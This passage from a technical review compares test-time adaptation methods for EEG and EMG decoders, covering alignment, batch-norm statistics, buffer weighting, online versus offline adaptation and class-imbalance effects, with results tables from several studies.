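The 2023 study by Wimpff and colleagues appears to be the only one that compares equal, linear and exponential weights in the same decoder. It uses two public datasets with nine people each. In the four-class dataset, people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue while 22 electrodes recorded their brain signals. Each person completed two sessions of 288 trials on different days. The two-class dataset has only left-hand and right-hand trials, recorded with three electrodes. Its first three sessions (400 trials in total) are for training, and its last two (320 trials in total) are for testing.

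In the cross-subject test, the network trains on eight people and decodes the ninth. In the cross-session test, it trains on a person's earlier recordings and decodes the same person's later ones. All the alignment variants keep the latest 32 trials in a buffer, and the exponential weights have a rate of 0.1. Every experiment ran with five random seeds, and the table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across seeds.

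| Method | Four-class, new person | Two-class, new person | Four-class, same person | Two-class, same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.38 ± 0.92 | 78.75 ± 0.95 | 76.16 ± 0.45 | 84.75 ± 0.24 |
| Euclidean, equal | 62.48 ± 0.68 | 79.21 ± 0.25 | 75.43 ± 0.35 | 81.25 ± 0.93 |
| Euclidean, linear | 62.74 ± 0.65 | 79.19 ± 0.22 | 75.32 ± 0.39 | 81.15 ± 0.89 |
| Euclidean, exponential | 62.45 ± 0.69 | 79.15 ± 0.18 | 75.32 ± 0.38 | 81.12 ± 0.96 |
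| Riemannian, equal | 63.64 ± 0.41 | 79.96 ± 0.29 | 76.91 ± 0.46 | 85.32 ± 0.52 |
| Riemannian, linear | 63.86 ± 0.38 | 80.11 ± 0.23 | 76.81 ± 0.42 | 85.30 ± 0.56 |
| Riemannian, exponential | 63.68 ± 0.29 | 80.22 ± 0.24 | 76.77 ± 0.39 | 85.37 ± 0.29 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 64.32 ± 0.91 | 81.70 ± 0.26 | 77.72 ± 0.69 | 85.54 ± 0.34 |

The weighting makes almost no difference. Across the table's eight comparisons of the three schemes, the gap between the best and the worst is never more than 0.29 percentage points, which on the four-class dataset is seven or eight trials out of 2,592. No scheme is consistently best. Equal weights come first in four comparisons, and linear and exponential weights in two each.

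In seven of the eight comparisons, the gap is also smaller than all three seed deviations. Those deviations may overstate the noise, because if the three schemes shared the same trained network, a lucky training run would improve all their results together. But the deviations leave out variation between people, and the sample has only nine people.

The type of mean matters more. Riemannian alignment beats Euclidean alignment in all twelve pairings, by between 0.75 and 4.25 points. Batch-norm adaptation, using statistics from the same 32-trial buffer, does better than either. It raises accuracy for new people by 6.9 points on the four-class dataset and 3.0 on the two-class one. Combining it with Riemannian alignment gives accuracies of up to 65.6 and 82.2 per cent, respectively. Linear and exponential weights differ by at most 0.24 points in these combinations too.

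### When Euclidean alignment does harm

For the same person on a later day, Euclidean alignment does worse than no adaptation, whichever weighting is used. The loss is less than a point on the four-class dataset but about 3.5 points on the two-class one. Adaptation has less room to help here than with a new person because the unadapted decoder already fits the user. Wimpff and colleagues suggest that Riemannian alignment does better because the geometric mean is more robust.

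That advantage can be large when the buffer contains a bad trial. If one of the 32 trials in an equally weighted buffer has 100 times the usual variance, the arithmetic mean is 4.1 times too high, and whitening halves the amplitude of every signal until the bad trial leaves the buffer. The geometric mean is only 1.15 times too high, and the amplitude falls by 7 per cent. Exponential weights don't prevent the problem. They make the bad trial distort the mean more at first and less later, but its total weight over its time in the buffer is the same.

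The recordings probably contained such trials. The study filtered out only frequencies above 40 Hz, which leaves in slow drifts and eye movements that can be much larger than the brain rhythms of interest. When Wimpff and colleagues also removed the low frequencies in their 2025 study, online Euclidean and Riemannian alignment differed by at most half a point.

The ranking of the two means doesn't hold everywhere. Haxel and colleagues compared them in a system that also trains on the true label after each trial. With three motor-imagery datasets and four networks, the Riemannian version was less accurate in ten of twelve cases, once by seven points. On one dataset of responses to flashing symbols, it was more accurate with all four networks. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Haxel and colleagues' Riemannian average is also exponential and the labels may have compensated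 for some errors in the reference. Together, the studies give no general reason to prefer either mean.

### How long the buffer should be

Wimpff and colleagues also varied the buffer size, but for batch-norm statistics rather than alignment. They compared three estimates: the buffer's statistics alone, an even blend of these with the source statistics, and an exponential average that starts at the source values. With small buffers, the buffer's statistics alone were too noisy, and the two estimates using source values did better. With 32 or more trials, all three were about equally accurate.

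The even blend does surprisingly well at 32 trials, given that it leaves half of the original shift in place for the whole session. If extra errors grow with the square of the remaining shift, as they roughly did in the image experiments, the blend should lose a quarter of the benefit, or about 1.7 points on the four-class dataset. The measured loss was 0.14 points, and on the two-class dataset the blend was slightly better than the buffer alone. This may be because halving the weight of the target estimate also quarters the effect of its noise, or because this decoder tolerates moderate errors in its statistics.

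*Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery*, a later paper, tests buffers of 8 to 128 trials on the same two-class dataset and on OpenBMI, a two-class dataset with 54 people. On the first dataset, accuracy rose from 80.6 per cent with 8 trials to 81.2 per cent with 24, then fell with larger buffers. On OpenBMI, it rose from 78.6 per cent with 8 trials to 79.1 per cent with 16, then fell to 78.9 per cent with 24 and further with larger buffers. These gains of 0.5 to 0.6 points are several times the deviation across random seeds, 0.1 points, but small next to the method's total gain of about five points over a single unadapted network.

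The paper attributes the decline with long buffers to outdated samples, but delayed adaptation could also explain it. The method doesn't start adapting until the buffer is full. Until then, it aligns trials with a reference matrix from the source people and leaves the weights unchanged. Each OpenBMI user has 200 test trials, so the decoder is unadapted for 64 per cent of them with a buffer of 128, compared with 12 per cent with a buffer of 24. A fair test of long buffers would start adapting at once and let the buffer fill during use.

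In this method, the buffer also supplies both the alignment matrix and the trials for entropy minimisation and two other training objectives. A batch of eight trials may be too small for training even if it is enough for alignment.

A separate test measured the effect of alignment alone. On the four-class dataset, with one random seed, the decoder averaged 40.0 per cent with the fixed source reference and 52.6 per cent with a reference from the latest 24 trials. Scores rose for all nine people. Updating the network's weights as well raised the average to 55.1 per cent, although scores fell slightly for three people.

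The gain of 12.6 points is more than twice what Wimpff and colleagues measured for Euclidean alignment on the same dataset. However, it started from 40.0 per cent, while their unadapted decoder scored 57.4 per cent. The two studies use different networks, but the lower starting point may also partly reflect the wrong reference matrix. A decoder trained on whitened signals needs whitened input, which another person's matrix doesn't produce.

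### Why the weights matter so little

The three weighting schemes in the 2023 study differ more than their results do. In a constant domain, the exponentially weighted estimate has 1.8 times the error variance of the equally weighted one, because its effective sample size is 17.7 trials instead of 32.

The ratio is large, but both errors are small. Suppose a new person's reference statistic differs from the source value by one between-trial standard deviation. After alignment, noise leaves about 3 per cent of the original squared error with equal weights, 4 per cent with linear weights and 6 per cent with exponential weights. If accuracy falls in proportion to the squared error, a gain of 5.1 points with equal weights would be only 0.13 points smaller with exponential weights. A study with nine people and five seeds can't detect such a small difference.

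The choice of weighting scheme would matter more if the shifts were smaller. If the person's statistic differed by half a standard deviation, the same calculation would predict a gap of 0.6 points. The measured gap was 0.03 points for Euclidean alignment and, for Riemannian alignment, 0.04 points in favour of exponential weights. This is consistent with a large shift between people, most of which even a rough estimate removes.

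Drift could also have made the schemes perform similarly. Exponential weights have half the mean age of equal weights here, so they lag half as far behind a moving domain. This advantage cancels their extra noise when the domain drifts by about 0.012 standard deviations per trial, or 3.4 over a session of 288 trials. Equal weights should be slightly better with slower drift, and exponential weights should be better with faster drift. The study did not measure drift, so its results can't show whether the domain was constant or drifted at a rate where the two effects balance.

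The formulas also leave out the fact that the buffer includes the trial the decoder is about to classify, so each trial partly normalises itself. The newest trial makes up 10 per cent of its own reference with exponential weights, compared with 3 per cent with equal weights. If a channel's variance is twice the average in one kind of trial and half the average in another, the ratio between the two should be 4, but it shrinks to 3.8 with equal weights and 3.4 with exponential ones. A decoder with its cut-off at the average still makes the same decisions, because the stronger trial stays above the average and the weaker one below it.

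### What an average over a session can hide

These results don't show that the schemes would perform equally well after a sudden change. The study doesn't simulate a loose electrode or any other change within a session, and it reports accuracy only as an average over all the trials. The 320 test trials of the two-class dataset come from two sessions, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the trials after the change of session.

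A session average would barely show the difference between the two buffers anyway. Suppose a jump halfway through a session of 288 trials makes all earlier trials useless as a reference, and the 5.1-point benefit of alignment falls in proportion to those trials' share of the weight. The total loss during recovery then equals that of 15.5 trials without any alignment for the equal buffer, and 7.9 for the exponential buffer. Averaged over the session, these losses are 0.27 and 0.14 points. But with the equal buffer, the user would have a noticeably worse decoder for a dozen trials or more.

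In the same scenario, an equal average over the whole history would lose far more, equivalent to about 100 unaligned trials, or 1.8 points over the session. In a constant domain, its advantage over the 32-trial buffer would be at most about 0.16 points, the gain from a perfect estimate if people differ by one standard deviation. On these assumptions, a buffer prevents a much larger loss when the domain changes than it causes when the domain is constant. Wimpff and colleagues did not include an unbuffered average in their comparison, so nobody has tested this prediction with their decoder.

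Unbuffered averages work over short sessions. In *T-TIME*, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of a standard network on three two-class datasets, with and without alignment to the equally weighted average of all trials so far. Alignment raised accuracy from 70.2 to 73.5 per cent in sessions of 144 trials, from 54.5 to 72.6 per cent in sessions of 100, and from 64.5 to 71.7 per cent in sessions of 200. The signals may not drift enough in such short sessions for old trials to do much harm.

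Haxel and colleagues replayed longer streams by joining all of a person's sessions into one recording. In one motor-imagery dataset this gives 600 trials from three sessions. They tested unsupervised adaptation alone on nine datasets with four networks each, and it raised accuracy in 26 of the 36 cases and lowered it in ten. Accuracy fell for three of the four networks on the 600-trial dataset. It fell for all four, by 3 to 6 points, on one dataset of responses to flashing symbols.

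These results can't be attributed to the exponential weights, because the unsupervised version also recomputes the batch-norm statistics from each single trial, without blending in source statistics, and such small samples were the ones that failed in the 2023 buffer test. A rate of 0.1 per trial, which gives nineteen effective trials, also covers different amounts of signal in different tasks. It covers 76 seconds when a trial lasts four seconds, but at most 19 seconds when a trial lasts one. Short memory alone doesn't explain the losses, though, because adaptation mostly helped on two other datasets with trials of 0.9 seconds.

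A network can also retain information from earlier trials in its weights, where the buffer's size doesn't limit it. The full 2023 method of Wimpff and colleagues adds entropy minimisation, updating the network whenever 32 new trials have replaced the old ones, or nine times in a session of 288 trials. This works well only if the network learns from softened labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes and so keep it from becoming overconfident. With softened labels, accuracy for new people was 67.3 per cent on the four-class dataset and 83.5 per cent on the two-class one. On the four-class dataset, three of the seven people who had been below 70 per cent, a common threshold for a usable interface, moved above it.

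The study then let this method adapt to a person's earlier recordings before the test session. This raised accuracy by another 1.7 points on the four-class dataset, but on the two-class dataset, adapting to all three earlier sessions lowered it by 1.4 points. The first two of these sessions had been recorded without feedback to the user, and adapting to them alone lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Adapting only to the third, which had feedback like the test sessions, left accuracy unchanged at 83.47 per cent. After 32 test trials the buffer contained nothing from any earlier session, so the lasting gains and losses must have come through the weights.

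### Muscle signals and growing trust in the target

Another method weights all samples in the stream equally and gradually replaces the source statistics with their average. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* applies this to electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. Ten people performed seven kinds of grasp, twelve times each per session, with 14 electrodes on the forearm. Each person completed ten sessions over five days. The network trained on the first five sessions and then decoded the last five, after the person had taken the electrodes off and put them back on.

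Without adaptation, accuracy on the grasps fell from 85.1 per cent in the training sessions to 56.6 per cent in the later sessions. Batch-norm adaptation raised it to 68.9 per cent, recovering a little over two fifths of the loss.

The method keeps a running mean and variance of each feature over all samples since the session began. At sample $t$, it gives these target statistics the weight

$$\alpha(t)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\beta t}{T}\right)$$

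and gives the source statistics the rest. $T$ is the expected number of samples in the session, and $\beta$ sets the speed. With $\beta=10$, for example, the source statistics are gone after a tenth of the session.

This schedule discards the source statistics more abruptly than the blend $N/(N+n)$. If both start adapting at the same speed, the blend still gives the source half the weight when the schedule gives it none. From then on, the schedule's estimate is an equally weighted average without a buffer, so it would respond slowly if an electrode slipped later.

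To find out how much to rely on a given amount of data, the study fixed $\alpha$, computed the target statistics from 2, 4, 7 or 14 repetitions, and tested the network on the rest of the session. Large values of $\alpha$ lowered accuracy with 2 or 4 repetitions and raised it with 7 or 14.

Two repetitions cover at most two of the seven grasps, so their average describes those grasps more than the new position of the electrodes. A lack of readings can't explain the result, because a four-second grasp yields 8,000 readings per electrode, which is plenty for a mean and a variance. The sample size that matters here is the number of repetitions, as it is the number of trials in EEG.

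Relying on a short sample can also make the network worse on the person's other sessions. After adapting to a tenth of a repetition, it was hardly any better on the current session and lost 9 percentage points on the others. With 21 repetitions, it gained 12 points on the current session but was still worse than the unadapted network on the others. Returning to the source statistics when a new session starts would avoid this loss.

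A different method in the same study needed much less data. It adjusts a small set of extra weights until the distribution of the target features matches that of the source features. The method gained about 13 points with either a tenth of a repetition or 21 repetitions, but needed around 100 gradient steps. A tenth of a repetition therefore contains useful information about the shift that the running mean and variance do not capture.

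The evidence for the growing schedule itself is thinner, because the study shows its error over time for only two people, each averaged over about 100 simulated streams. The fastest setting made one person's error swing up and down before it settled, while slower settings improved more smoothly but took longer. No single value of $\beta$ was best throughout the session.

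## Brain-signal recordings replayed to compare online with offline adaptation

A reference matrix computed before a session is available from the first trial but may be out of date, while one computed during the session is current but starts from almost no data. Replay studies have produced different results about which is better, partly because "offline" means an earlier recording in some of them and the whole test recording in others.

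### Statistics from an earlier run or an earlier day

Wimpff and colleagues (2025) compared online with offline adaptation on recordings from 133 people in two public datasets of imagined left-hand and right-hand movements. In Dreyer2023, 79 people each completed six runs of 40 trials in one session, with sham feedback in the first two runs and feedback from a simple decoder in the last four. In Lee2019 (also called OpenBMI), 54 people each completed 100 trials without feedback on one day and 100 with feedback on another. The researchers treated the earlier part of each dataset as calibration data and tested only on the later part, which has 160 trials per person in Dreyer2023 and 100 in Lee2019.

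The decoder is trained on the calibration parts of everyone except the test person. It classifies a one-second window sixteen times per second and averages the probabilities into one decision per trial. The offline versions compute the test person's reference statistics from that person's calibration part and keep them fixed. The online versions do not use the calibration part. Online alignment averages all the windows so far with equal weights and no buffer, and online batch-norm adaptation uses the rate of 0.001 per window described earlier.

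That rate sounds tiny, but a Dreyer2023 trial has 61 windows. The weight left on the source values after one trial and after 40 trials is

$$0.999^{61}\approx 0.94\quad\text{and}\quad 0.999^{61\times 40}\approx 0.09.$$

One trial therefore replaces about 6 per cent of the source statistics, and 40 trials replace about 91 per cent. The average weight of the source statistics over the whole test is 10 per cent in Dreyer2023 and 22 per cent in Lee2019, which has fewer trials and only 45 windows per trial.

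The table gives the percentage of test trials that the decoder classified correctly.

| Adaptation to the new person | Dreyer2023 | Lee2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| Offline, Euclidean alignment | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Offline, Riemannian alignment | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Offline, batch-norm adaptation | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| Online, Euclidean alignment | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Online, Riemannian alignment | 70.9 | 76.9 |
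| Online, batch-norm adaptation | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| Labelled fine-tuning with Euclidean alignment | 72.5 | 70.7 |

Online adaptation beat offline adaptation in every pairing, including those for two combinations of alignment with batch-norm adaptation and for the benchmark, a simpler decoder by Kumar and colleagues. The gap was 0.5 to 1.9 points on Dreyer2023 and 1.7 to 6.4 points on Lee2019.

The online versions most likely do better because their data are more recent, so this result doesn't show that streaming is better in itself. They take their statistics from the test session, while the offline versions take theirs from an earlier run in Dreyer2023 and from a different day in Lee2019, where the gap is much larger.

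The error formulas show how little the signals have to change for this to happen. Suppose that a reference value moves by $\Delta$ between the two days of Lee2019 and varies between trials with variance $\sigma^2$. An offline average over 100 calibration trials then has an expected squared error of $\Delta^2+\sigma^2/100$ throughout the test. An online average has an error of $\sigma^2/n$ at the $n$-th trial, and over a test of 100 trials this averages

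$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{100}\right)\approx 0.052\,\sigma^2.$$

The online average is more accurate overall once $\Delta$ exceeds about a fifth of $\sigma$. For Dreyer2023, with 80 calibration trials and 160 test trials, the threshold is about 0.15.

On Lee2019, offline alignment was worse than no adaptation. Unaligned signals from 53 people have many different covariance matrices, so a decoder trained on them must learn to handle that variation. A decoder trained only on aligned signals has no training examples with a wrong reference, so an outdated matrix may harm it more. This would also explain why offline batch-norm adaptation, which starts from the unaligned decoder, lost only 0.8 points.

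Fine-tuning the network on the new person's labelled calibration trials gave the best result on Dreyer2023, but on Lee2019 it left the decoder less accurate than without adaptation, even though the labels were correct. Wimpff and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the change of day and the lack of feedback in the first session. The fine-tuned network also took its reference statistics from that session, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from outdated weights and how much from outdated statistics.

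The study's significance tests compare each method with Kumar and colleagues' decoder in the same setting, so the stars next to an online result mean that the method beat that decoder online, not that it beat offline adaptation. For Euclidean alignment, the gap between online and offline is about one trial per person on Dreyer2023 and six on Lee2019. The gap on Lee2019 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be almost three standard errors from zero even if it varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, as the accuracies do. The gap on Dreyer2023 could easily be due to chance.

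### Offline and online estimates from the same session

*T-TIME* comes closer to a fair test of streaming. Li and colleagues computed the offline reference from all the trials in the test session, including those after the trial being classified, and the online reference from only the trials so far. Both versions use EEGNet, a compact network, to decode the same trials. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

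| Test session | No alignment | Offline, all trials | Online, trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 trials, 9 people | 70.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| 100 trials, 14 people | 54.5 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| 200 trials, 12 people | 64.5 | 72.5 | 71.7 |

When both estimates come from the same session, offline alignment is slightly better, with online alignment achieving 90 to 97 per cent of offline alignment's gain. With an older type of decoder, which classifies the power of a few fixed combinations of channels, online alignment was a point worse than offline alignment on the first dataset and slightly better on the other two.

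The small loss is about as large as the cold start should cause. If a new person differs from the training population by one between-trial standard deviation, the noise in an online average leaves 3 to 5 per cent of the original squared error over sessions of this length. The measured losses are 3 to 10 per cent of the gain, but they are no larger than about one standard deviation across random seeds, so they don't test the formula precisely.

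The offline version is also of little use for real-time control, because it can't classify any trial until the session is over. A practical alternative would be to collect a few dozen unlabelled trials at the start of the session, estimate the reference from them and then freeze it. None of these studies compares a reference frozen this way with one that keeps adapting, so they don't show whether later updates are worthwhile.

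Li and colleagues also compared methods that update the network's weights. Their own online method minimises entropy, with an extra term to discourage predicting one class too often. It aligns from the first trial and, once eight trials have arrived, updates the weights after every trial. With a single network it scored 76.4, 78.3 and 77.8 per cent on the three datasets. The best offline method that did not use source data scored 77.2, 77.0 and 76.6 per cent, although it had access to the whole session. Here too, adapting online lowered the score little or not at all.

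A further test used a second session from the same people. One version adapted its weights to the first session and then kept them fixed, while another adapted only during the second session.

| Weight updates | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| First session only | 75.2% | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Second session only | 77.4% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Both sessions | 77.1% | 81.6% | 77.6% |

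Adapting to the earlier session improved accuracy on all three datasets, and on one of them it helped more than adapting during the test. In the study's general procedure, all four versions also align each session to its own trials. Weights from an earlier session can therefore be useful even if its reference statistics are not.

### Adaptation across many sessions

A longer series of recordings supports this division. In *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues (2025) replayed data from 61 people who had each completed 7 to 11 sessions. The second session was eight weeks after the first, and the rest followed every two or three days. In one task, people moved a cursor left or right by imagining moving the hand on that side. In the other, they moved it up by imagining moving both hands and down by resting.

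For each person, the decoder was trained on the first sessions of the other 60 people and then decoded that person's later sessions, each with 150 trials per task. The table gives its accuracy with the two kinds of online adaptation switched on or off.

| Online adaptation | Left/right | Up/down |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean alignment and batch-norm adaptation | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Alignment only | 71.0% | 69.3% |
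| Batch-norm adaptation only | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Neither | 57.9% | 59.9% |

Adaptation appears to add 15 or 16 points, compared with 2.9 for the same combination on both datasets in the study of 133 people. The paper doesn't report whether the network was retrained without alignment for the last two rows. If it wasn't, a network trained on whitened signals was tested on raw ones in those rows, which exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. On the up/down task, the fully adapted network was also no more accurate than the simple decoder people used during the recordings, so 59.9 per cent is a poor measure of what is possible without adaptation.

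On the left/right task, adding batch-norm adaptation to alignment gained 3 points (p = 0.061), which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points even with 61 people. If responses to adaptation varied as much among people in Dreyer2023, the 0.7-point advantage of online over offline alignment there would be well within the noise.

The study combines labelled data from earlier days with online statistics, but does not test offline adaptation without labels. Fine-tuning on all of a person's earlier sessions, starting each round from the previous round's weights, raised accuracy to 78.8 per cent on the left/right task and 79.8 per cent on the up/down task. When each round used only the latest session and started from the source network, accuracy was 75.1 and 77.1 per cent.

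Labels from earlier days therefore helped here, although they did harm on Lee2019. One possible reason is the fresh reference statistics. Another is that every session in this dataset had live feedback, while the Lee2019 labels came from a session without it. Using more sessions also helped, which fits Wimpff and colleagues' suggestion that a single session may not represent a person well.

### Updating after every trial

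Duan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptation via Dual-Stage Alignment and Self-Supervision*, object that *T-TIME* slows calibration by waiting for eight trials. The wait delays only *T-TIME*'s weight updates. Their method updates everything after each trial.

The method's reference matrix starts at the average of the training data, and each new trial counts as much as 500 training trials. The batch-norm statistics move 70 per cent of the way towards each new trial, so the source values have only 9 per cent of the weight after two trials. The method then takes a gradient step towards a confident prediction, using a softened version of the network's own output as the label.

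Duan and colleagues tested it on five datasets with seven networks. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points for motor imagery and by 4.9 points for a task in which people choose a command by looking at one of several flickering lights. On the larger flicker dataset, with 35 people and 40 possible commands, they also switched parts of the method on and off. The table averages these results over four networks.

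| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Batch-norm adaptation only | 64.7% |
| Weight updates only | 63.7% |
| Alignment only | 71.7% |
| Alignment and batch-norm adaptation | 71.9% |
| Alignment and weight updates | 72.5% |
| All three | 74.2% |

Alignment accounts for two thirds of the gain. Without it, weight updates lower accuracy by 3 points, probably because the network learns from too many wrong predictions. After alignment and batch-norm adaptation, the same updates raise it by 2.3 points.

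Updating from eight trials at a time instead of one made little difference, raising the full method's accuracy by 0.3 points. *T-TIME* also performed about equally well with either batch size in these experiments. It scored 75.7 per cent on the flicker datasets and 75.1 on motor imagery with single trials, and 75.4 and 75.5 with batches of eight. The new method beat the better version of *T-TIME* by about a point on the flicker datasets and 0.7 points on motor imagery.

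Single-trial statistics don't always work so well. *EDAPT*'s unlabelled steps include recomputing the batch-norm statistics from each trial alone. In the three datasets that Haxel and colleagues present as representative, these steps changed accuracy by an average of −0.8 points for motor imagery, +0.8 for flickering lights and −4.3 for detecting the brain's response to a rare target.

*EDAPT* gets most of its improvement from the true labels it receives after each prediction. Once 20 trials have arrived, it trains the network on the latest 50. Without the unlabelled steps, this training raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 4.5 points for motor imagery, 4 for rare targets and 2.5 for flickering lights. Adding the unlabelled steps lowered motor-imagery accuracy by nearly 2 points and raised accuracy slightly on the other two tasks.

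The overall gains of *EDAPT* are good evidence for continual learning when the system knows what it asked the user to do, as in a training exercise. They can't support a claim about unlabelled adaptation, because when someone steers a wheelchair with the interface, nobody supplies the right answer after each command.

Computing time is not a serious obstacle for any of these methods. *T-TIME* takes about 5 milliseconds to update the alignment on an ordinary processor, and 34 to 61 milliseconds to update the network after the prediction. *EDAPT*'s labelled update usually takes less than 200 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, but it can take several seconds without one.

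### A benchmark in which adaptation often did harm

Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from big collections of unlabelled recordings. Lee et al. kept four such models frozen, trained a small classifier on top of each, and then adapted them to new patients. The benchmark's five datasets cover abnormal recordings, brief events such as seizure-like spikes, epileptic seizures, and sleep stages measured on the scalp or in the ear.

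It compares three methods. Tent, the entropy-minimising method described earlier, works online. SHOT works offline. It passes through the whole test set, assigns provisional labels, and then updates the layers that compute the features. T3A works online without gradient steps. It replaces the classifier's vector for each class with the average features of the samples it confidently assigned to that class.

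The table shows changes in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class), averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Operation | Gradient steps | Average change | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tent* | Online | Yes | −12.6 points | 0 of 20 |
| SHOT | Offline | Yes | −10.7 points | 5 of 20 |
| T3A | Online | No | +3.1 points | 11 of 20 |

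Lee and colleagues conclude that the kind of update matters more than whether a method works online or offline. The results fit this, since the two gradient methods, one online and one offline, did similar harm. But the benchmark does not run any method both ways, and SHOT is the only offline one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mode.

The conclusion is also consistent with the large online advantage on Lee2019. SHOT adapts to the same recordings it is scored on, so its data are as recent as those of the online methods. *T-TIME* compared online and offline adaptation in the same way and also found little difference. The large gap appeared only where the offline statistics came from another day.

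Adaptation usually helped in the motor-imagery studies but often did harm in this benchmark, and this disagreement is harder to explain. The choice of methods is probably a large part of the reason. None of the three aligns the signals to the new patient, and the experiments of Duan and colleagues suggest that weight updates can do harm without that step. In their motor-imagery tests, *Tent* also lowered average accuracy, by 1.8 points without alignment and 2.8 with it. In the *T-TIME* experiments it changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against using these gradient methods on EEG as they are, but it provides little evidence about replacing reference statistics.

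The models also had more opportunity to go wrong, because *Tent* carries its changes through the whole stream without a reset, and the benchmark used fixed settings because choosing them for each dataset would have required labels. With one of the models, *Tent* removed almost all agreement beyond chance between predicted and true sleep stages on the scalp recordings. Larger batches reduced the harm in some cases but did not make the gains consistent.

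The online updates are also infrequent, because each one needs a batch of 64, 128 or 256 segments. A sleep segment lasts 30 seconds, so a batch of sleep data covers from 32 minutes to more than two hours. That delay may be acceptable for analysing a night's sleep, but a motor-imagery session would be over before the decoder's first update.

How well T3A performs depends on the measure of success. It was the most stable method in the benchmark, but it lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points on the three *T-TIME* datasets and by 11 points on average in Duan and colleagues' motor-imagery tests. Li and colleagues suspect that reliable class averages are hard to build from high-dimensional features, which would be a bigger problem in short sessions.

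About 70 per cent of T3A's average gain in the benchmark comes from the seizure dataset. With one model, balanced accuracy there rose by 18.9 points from about 56 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random seizure segment above a random other segment, rose by only 1.1 points. T3A therefore hardly improved the model's ability to tell seizures from other activity, and most of the gain must have come from a change in how readily the model labelled segments as seizures. On the dataset of brief events, balanced accuracy rose with all four models while agreement beyond chance fell with all four, which suggests that T3A found more of the rare events but made more mistakes on the common ones.

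## Tests on streams with unbalanced classes and changing domains

In most of the replayed motor-imagery recordings, each class occurs equally often and in mixed order, because the experimenters told people what to imagine. But someone steering a wheelchair chooses the commands and may need "left" nine times out of ten. The average signal then shifts even though the electrodes and the user's brain rhythms have not changed.

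### Why a running mean confuses classes with domains

Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, analyse what this does to Riemannian alignment. With a single channel, the argument is short. Write the log power of trial $i$ as

$$s_i=a+b_{y_i}+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $a$ is the domain's offset, $b_{y_i}$ is the effect of the trial's class and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If class $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$, the running mean approaches $a+\sum_k\pi_kb_k$. Subtracting it leaves

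$$b_{y_i}-\sum_k\pi_kb_k+\varepsilon_i.$$

The offset is gone, as intended, but the average class effect is gone too. This is harmless if each class is as frequent in the target domain as it was in the source domain, because the same amount was missing from the signals the decoder was trained on. Otherwise, every trial is shifted relative to those signals.

Suppose two classes have means of +1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's cut-off is 0. If 90 per cent of the stream comes from the class at +1, the running mean is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. Subtracting this mean from each input has the same effect as moving the cut-off to 0.8.

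| Cut-off | Correct, common class | Correct, rare class | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adaptation) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 (running mean) | 58% | 96% | 62% | 77% |
| −1.1 (best overall) | 98% | 46% | 93% | 72% |

Re-centring lowers overall accuracy by 22 points. A classifier given the class frequencies would move its cut-off in the opposite direction, to favour the common class. Balanced accuracy, which most of the EEG studies below use, falls by only 7 points, so it understates the harm to a user who mostly issues one command.

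Equal class frequencies don't prevent the problem if the classes arrive in runs. Suppose 100 samples of one class alternate with 100 of the other. An average over a long history stays near 0, and accuracy stays near 84 per cent. A buffer of 32 samples fills with the current class, which puts the cut-off in the middle of that class, and the classifier is then right half the time. Its accuracy over a whole run is about 60 per cent. With exponential weights at a rate of 0.1, accuracy is about 56 per cent.

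A longer memory helps when the stream contains runs of one class, but it takes longer to adjust after an abrupt change of domain. The mean alone is not enough to choose the right memory length, because a run of one class can shift it exactly as a slipped electrode would.

### Correcting the class error in EEG

Li, Kawanabe and Kobler's remedy, SPDIM, keeps the alignment and adds a correction matrix $\Phi$ after it. If $C_i$ is the covariance of a trial and $\bar R$ is the Riemannian mean, the decoder works from

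$$\Phi^{1/2}\,\bar R^{-1/2}C_i\bar R^{-1/2}\,\Phi^{1/2}.$$

The correction starts at the identity matrix, and the network's weights stay fixed. Without labels, SPDIM chooses $\Phi$ by information maximisation, which means minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_iH(p_i)-H(\bar p),$$

where $p_i$ holds the predicted class probabilities for trial $i$, $\bar p$ is their average and $H$ is the entropy. Confident predictions lower the first term. Subtracting $H(\bar p)$ discourages the model from assigning every trial to one class.

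But $H(\bar p)$ is largest when the model predicts all classes equally often, so this objective also favours balanced classes. In the example above, if the classifier's probabilities are correct for balanced classes, the objective is about −0.24 with the cut-off at 0 and −0.26 with the cut-off at 0.8. Information maximisation would therefore choose the harmful cut-off. Real EEG features have many dimensions and may separate the classes better, so experiments are needed to tell whether the method works there.

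Sleep staging is a natural test because people spend different shares of the night in each of the five stages. Li, Kawanabe and Kobler trained and tested on four public datasets, always testing on people whose recordings were not in the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for the same type of network.

| Adaptation | 394 patients | 32 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
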